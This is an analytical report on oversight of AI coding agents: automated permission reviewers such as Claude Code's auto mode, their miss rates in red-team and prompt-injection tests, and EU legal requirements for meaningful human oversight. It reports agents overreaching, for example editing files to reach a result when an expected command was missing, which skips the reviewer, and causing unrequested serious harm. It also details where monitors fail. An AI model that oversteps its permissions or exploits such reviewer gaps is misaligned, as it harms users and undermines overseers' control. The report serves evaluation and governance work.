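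Handing control back to a person after three blocked actions doesn't guarantee that they will see a persistent problem. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, an agent would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The attempts probably aren't independent, because a reviewer that interpreted the user correctly the first time may do so again.

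Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions.

Part of the problem was that edits to project files skip the reviewer, and these made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. The agent sometimes edited a file to get the same result when a command it expected wasn't available. The reviewer also did poorly on the 160 actions it checked, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the safe ones.

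Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. A company whose developers write vague requests should expect results between the two. It could probably get better results by asking developers to name the exact branch, folder or database they mean.

### Outside tests in August

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a two-week trial with Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the software reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. The share of all attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

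That figure includes attacks Anthropic had seen while making the improvements. Apollo also kept a separate set of attacks hidden. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on the hidden set also started at 12%, it would have ended at about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. The 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally do unprompted.

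Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models even without it. Auto-review made a much larger difference for the OpenAI model, which had a 19.03% attack success rate with full access. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

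### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Serious harm that no one had explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or more on a scale of 10, where 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

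Users chose which sessions ran in auto mode, so the two groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out on average. People who had adopted the new feature may have been more skilled or had better backups than those who kept the old default. They may also have saved manual approval for dangerous work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic post about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from auto mode to checking each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review is better.

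Comparing only flagged sessions can also make one mode look safer when it isn't. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, because auto mode sessions are longer and contain more that looks suspicious, the rate is 2.4%. These rates match the published percentages, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes.

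The bias could also make auto mode look worse than it is, because longer sessions give an agent more chances to do harm. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions in each group, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. The comparison is encouraging because it concerns real work, but it can't show that switching a particular team to auto mode would reduce harm by more than half. A company could test this by randomly assigning the starting mode for similar, low-risk projects and counting harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

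### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Aleinikov (2026) notes in *Claude Code Modes Compared* that version 2.1.283 had extended this default more widely by late September. According to Anthropic's latest documentation, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, on every plan and through every cloud provider. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would follow the next week.

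Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Recent versions also start in Manual mode when they run without a user present, and then deny actions that need approval unless a rule or another program approves them. Users can choose a different starting mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

OpenAI's approach is more limited. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) reports that Codex applies Auto-review by default, where available, when the user selects a specialised cybersecurity model.

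Many people never change a default setting. Before August, developers had to opt in to having software approve actions, but this is now the default for many of them. A company that hasn't made a deliberate choice should check which mode its developers are using.

### Should software replace human review?

Monperrus expects human review of agent-written code to become a formality and argues that agents should do the reviewing instead. People review code to find faults, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes, and Monperrus thinks agents can do all four at lower cost. Humans would approve only high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

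The criticism of human review is convincing, but it doesn't show that agents review well. Much of the evidence Monperrus cites is about how well agents write and repair code, or how useful their review comments are. It doesn't compare faults in finished products between teams that kept human review and teams that dropped it.

In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, says reviewers start well but soon do a poor job. Amazon instead holds the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if they didn't approve each step. Amazon's logs name the person the agent acted for. This gives people a reason to deploy agents carefully, but holding someone responsible after an accident doesn't stop the action that caused it.

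Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to infrastructure. Some of its customers review other kinds of actions themselves. Vorwerck mentions a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Nuro who checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that oversight degrades the overseer, but conclude that developers should rebuild human oversight instead of giving up on it. They recommend the breaks, practice and deliberate friction described earlier. The healthcare platform studied by Ferris and Bonilla offers another way. The operator approved each change and also controlled what the agents could access. She didn't trust a test just because it passed, so the team checked tests by recreating the failures they were meant to detect.

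All of these positions leave some decisions to people, so they are closer than they sound. For routine actions, the evidence favours software over the inattentive human review it usually replaces. It doesn't show that people then review the remaining decisions any better, and in Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts did worse. Anyone who hands routine review to software should therefore still test the people who keep the important decisions.

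### Shared blind spots

The reviewer and the agent may make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same company. Claude models review Claude's actions, and a Codex agent reviews Codex. Monperrus acknowledges this risk for code review and suggests seeking agreement from several independent agents. Two reviewers that each missed 17% of dangerous actions would both miss about 3% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 17% if they missed the same actions.

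Anthropic's results are consistent with some overlap. Its reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of the real cases in which Claude had overreached. However, the real cases may have been harder because they depended on what a user had meant.

Using a reviewer model from another company doesn't help when neither model has the necessary information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of the command "make clean", which usually deletes temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can be harmless in one project and destroy the source code in another.

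They tested this with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly damaged files, and 102 safe copies with the same request and command. With auto mode as the reviewer, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent came from the company behind the GLM models and the reviewing model from OpenAI, so a shared model family can't explain the failures. (For the same reason, the figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold.)

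Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the environment. A reviewer then receives a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer, with the same agent and reviewing model, harm fell to 6.9%. In a separate version of the test, giving a reviewer the report also cut unnecessary blocking from 61.8% of the safe copies to 1.0%.

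Caper can't undo anything that leaves the copy, such as an e-mail, so it has to block network access during the trial run. A tool could also behave differently when it runs again after the trial. Within those limits, the experiment suggests that showing a reviewer the consequences of a command may help more than adding a second reviewer that reads the same text.

### When the vendor judges its own product

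Most of the favourable figures come from companies that sell these reviewers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, and reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic chose most of the tests and paid for others. OpenAI's 90% catch rate for overreach comes from artificial cases it made itself.

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates, but they chose difficult tasks, and Wu, Chen and colleagues were also promoting a system of their own. The hidden set in the Apollo trial is more convincing than a purely internal test because Anthropic could not adjust the reviewer to it. The March figures are out of date because the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then and now uses Sonnet 5 by default. The best test for a company is to run the current version on dangerous actions from its own incident log.

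The developer Simon Willison, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, distrusts AI-based protection against malicious instructions because it doesn't always give the same answer. A fixed rule that prohibits an action is consistent, which is a good reason to use fixed rules for anything that must never happen. But AI's inconsistency isn't a reason to prefer human reviewers, who are inconsistent too.

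### Who checks the reviewer?

Oversight of the automated reviewer can also become nominal, if people are formally responsible for it but wouldn't notice if it stopped working. In the project that Ferris and Bonilla studied, one audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so missing checks weren't counted. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that the backup was usable. In the most damaging case, a monitor misclassified a long-running task as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

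Auto mode avoids one of these problems by denying an action when the reviewer gives no verdict, but other problems remain. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of one Gusto team's sessions included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is effective. But neither a count of blocks nor a count of human refusals can show how many dangerous actions got through. In most sessions, a block comes with only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", so people have little to help them judge whether it was right.

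Checking a sample of allowed actions is a slow way to find the dangerous ones. In the earlier example with 100 dangerous actions a day, the reviewer allows about 99,500 actions, of which 17 are dangerous. People inspecting 1,000 of these a day would come across a dangerous one about every six days, and people tend to miss rare dangers.

Planted actions are a better test of the software, as they are of human reviewers. Software doesn't get tired, so a company can test it on hundreds of dangerous actions at once and repeat the test after every update. If it catches 83 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is about 75% to 89%. The test should use the company's real settings, because a small mistake in them can disable much of the protection. For example, if an administrator adds a rule to one of auto mode's block lists without the marker that keeps the built-in rules, the new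 list replaces them all.

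## Judging whether oversight meets legal requirements

Testing its reviewers shows a company roughly how many dangerous actions they stop, but not whether its oversight is lawful. The most relevant EU laws are the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts important decisions about people that a computer makes alone.

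Both laws cover an agent that reads job applications and proposes which ones to reject. Suppose it makes 600 proposals a day, and one recruiter approves or refuses each of them. Even if the recruiter does nothing else for eight hours, each applicant gets 48 seconds.

### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems used in certain areas. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists these areas, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The recruitment agent belongs to the first group. A coding agent usually belongs to neither,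 so Article 14 would not apply to the deleted branches or to most of the coding incidents described earlier.

A company can't avoid the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A company that builds its own agent to sift CVs may take on the duties of a provider (whoever develops a system or markets it under their own name) as well as those of a deployer (whoever uses it).

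Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The definition of a significant change will matter a lot for agents, because companies often replace the underlying model.

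A related duty already applies, though the July amendments weakened it. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

Official guidance on Article 14 is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. A draft European standard on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

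### What Article 14 requires

The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, starts by requiring that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

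The provider must then supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What overseers must be able to do | In the recruitment example |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the agent misreads foreign qualifications, and notice if rejections suddenly double |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that they may accept a rejection just because the agent proposed it |
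| Interpret the output correctly | Tell whether a low score means a weak application or missing data |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the agent before it sends more rejection letters |

The provision on automation bias is weak. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, not that they resist it, so a provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of experiments found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

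None of the five abilities concerns time. The recruiter with 48 seconds per applicant might understand the agent perfectly, know about automation bias and have a working stop button. Whether this arrangement complies depends on how strictly the word "effectively" is interpreted. Read together with the stated purpose of reducing risks, the word should rule out a workload that makes real review impossible, but no court has yet had to decide this.

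Article 14 requires a minimum number of reviewers in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for police, migration and border authorities, and it doesn't specify how carefully the reviewers must check the match.

### How provider and deployer share the work

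The provider has to build some oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, and identify any others that the deployer should put in place. For the recruitment agent, the provider might build the stop button and specify that nobody should review more than 100 applications a day.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace.

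These duties come closer to what reviewers need than Article 14 does. A recruiter who can object but can't reinstate anyone lacks the required "authority". "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough colleagues to share the work. If the provider's instructions set a limit of 100 reviews a day and the company assigns 600, an inspector can show a breach without having to define effective oversight.

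Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers more practical advice in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025). It recommends a "forced error" mode, which produces wrong outputs to test whether overseers notice them. In one example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and enter the correct one.

AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a planted mistake in live use could cause a real one. That restriction makes sense for insulin doses, but a test before launch can't show whether people still pay attention months later. Permission prompts can be tested in live use without this risk, because the planted actions described earlier never run.

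For high-risk uses, AESIA's guide also generally advises that a person validate every action, even when there are many, although it acknowledges that high volume often makes this impossible. This advice fits poorly with the evidence on volume, because the recruiter with 600 applications would be following it with only 48 seconds for each. A company that follows it has to add reviewers or slow the agent down to allow more time for each action.

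### When human involvement is too slight under the GDPR

Data protection law has dealt with nominal oversight for longer. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application can have such an effect. Solely automated decisions with these effects are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

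The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put a person in the process. If a recruiter considers the agent's proposal but makes the actual decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. The test is therefore how much the person has to contribute.

EU data protection authorities explained what counts as human oversight in their guidelines on automated decision-making, revised in 2018. A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the system's results without actually influencing them does not count as oversight.

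The UK Information Commissioner's Office has given similar guidance on AI. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show from their records that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may in effect be solely automated. This is a better test than the approval rate alone.

#### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a computer-generated score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the result to lenders. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision.

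The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low. The judges were also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because they would have to ask the bank how the score was calculated, and the bank generally wouldn't know.

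By analogy, the recruitment agent's proposal might itself count as the decision if the recruiter rejects nearly everyone the agent marks down. The analogy may not hold, because SCHUFA's score passed from one company to another. It is also unclear how a court would treat a reviewer who reads every application and agrees with the agent 97% of the time. Such a reviewer influences the result, but the company would need evidence of that influence.

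#### Uber's account reviews

A Dutch case shows what happens when that evidence is missing. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person.

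Nominal oversight has different consequences under the two laws. Under the GDPR, the company can no longer argue that a human made the decision, so it needs one of the three legal grounds and the safeguards that go with it. Under the AI Act, the system is high-risk with or without a reviewer, and poor oversight can itself be a breach. The GDPR test already applies, but only to decisions about people, so it wouldn't cover an agent that deletes a company's source code.

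### What governments advise about agents

Guidance written for agents covers more kinds of work than these laws do, but most of it is voluntary. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which asks organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. The framework warns that people trust capable agents too readily, especially when the agents have a good record, and recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

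The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) compares this framework with guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and a Chinese standards committee, TC260. Both bodies treat the exploitation of reviewers' cognitive limits as a distinct risk of agents. TC260 also calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations.

Companies raised the same problem in March 2026, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology consulted on the security of AI agents. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that agents should escalate only uncertain or high-impact actions. All three companies sell agents and benefit commercially from fewer interruptions. Still, the experiments with planted actions support the diagnosis of approval fatigue better than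 they support Microsoft's remedy.

Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates that it is reliable. A long run of approvals would not demonstrate reliability if nobody read the requests, and the same is true for Hedwig, the coding agent that learns from its user's answers.

The guidance has little detail on how much one person can review. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load but give no figure, so a deployer has to justify its own limit.

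### Do oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm even when organisations follow them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green says the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a system's errors and correcting its biases. He argues that the policies still make the systems seem safe, so governments adopt algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

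Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the algorithm. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* calls this a promising alternative to the Act's approach.

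One reply is that Green's criticism applies to a rule that merely puts a person in the process, whereas Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. A company can test whether oversight is effective. If the recruiter misses 80% of planted errors, the requirement gives the company a reason to change or abandon the arrangement.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough. The Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate. Most people would call the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught ineffective, but an inspector would have no official threshold for judging a reviewer who caught 50%.

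The reply is right in principle, but it depends on somebody running the tests. For most of the listed areas of use, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system. If the provider only confirms that a stop button and a training course exist, Green's criticism applies in full. If it tests reviewers under a realistic workload, the two positions are close, because Green also wants evidence that the oversight works. They still differ on who decides, since Green would give the public a say before a government adopts the system.

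### Who gets the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure even if they had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. They also found that Uber had done too little to counter complacency among its drivers and had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but alerted the driver only in the last fraction of a second. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment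 in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Someone who approves an agent's actions can have little chance to catch its mistakes. If a recruiter wrongly rejects a qualified applicant after a 48-second review, the log shows the recruiter's name and a deliberate click. It probably doesn't show that 599 other applications were waiting, or that the agent's summary left out a relevant degree.

The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, and companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the reviewer. AESIA's guide may even encourage this, because one passage assigns final responsibility for a decision to the people who interact with the system. Another passage more sensibly refers to the responsible people at the provider and at the organisation that uses the system. Amazon holds the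 person who deploys an agent responsible, which is also fairer if that person can limit what the agent does.

A practical way to assess blame is to show the same request to several competent colleagues, with the same information, workload and time as the original reviewer. If most of them also approve it, the fault lies mainly in how the oversight was arranged. If nearly all of them refuse it, the case for holding the reviewer responsible is stronger.

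### What a deployer could show an inspector

Many companies would struggle to prove that anyone oversees their systems. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible but not whether that person has the time, skill or power to stop anything. The article also finds that few companies have recorded in writing why a system is or isn't high-risk.

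The following records would make a stronger file:

| Evidence | What it can show | Legal duty it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A written decision on whether the system is high-risk | That the company considered how it really uses the agent | AI Act, Article 6, which determines whether Articles 14 and 26 apply |
| The provider's instructions, with notes on how the company follows them | That settings and workloads stay within the stated limits | AI Act, Article 26(1) |
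| Names of overseers, their training and their written authority to refuse | That suitable people do the reviewing | AI Act, Article 26(2) |
| A workload calculation based on timed, careful reviews | That reviewers have enough time | "Necessary support" in AI Act, Article 26(2); meaningful involvement under GDPR, Article 22 |
| Copies of what reviewers saw | That they had the facts they needed | AI Act, Article 14(4); GDPR, Article 22 |
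| Results of tests with planted errors, including false alarms | That reviewers can tell bad outputs from good ones | AI Act, Article 14(1) and 14(4); GDPR, Article 22 |
| A timed exercise in stopping the agent | That people can halt it before serious harm | AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(5) |
| Logs of each proposal, the final action and who or what approved it | That reviewers change some outcomes, and that software didn't answer for them | AI Act, Article 26(6); GDPR, Article 22 |
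| A data protection impact assessment that describes the human role | That the company examined the risks to people before starting | GDPR, Article 35; AI Act, Article 26(9) |

Article 14 binds the provider, but a deployer's test results can show whether the provider's design works in practice. They can also help the deployer defend its choice of overseers.

An inspector could start with the workload calculation, because it takes only a minute to check. If a careful review of an application takes three minutes, 600 reviews a day take 30 hours, so the company needs at least four full-time recruiters. If its file names only one, the oversight doesn't meet the requirement. Having four recruiters doesn't guarantee that they review applications well, so the inspector should then ask for the planted-error results and who chose the errors. Logs of refusals are only supporting evidence, for the reasons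 given earlier.

A company may hesitate to run such tests because a bad result could count against it. But it would be in a weaker position if an applicant proved the same failure in court and the company had never tested for it. If the company responds to a poor result by reducing reviewers' workload and giving them clearer information, and the second result is better, that is good evidence that it takes the duty seriously. The results for individual reviewers are personal data too, so the company should decide in advance who may see them, how long to keep them, and whether a low score can affect someone's job.
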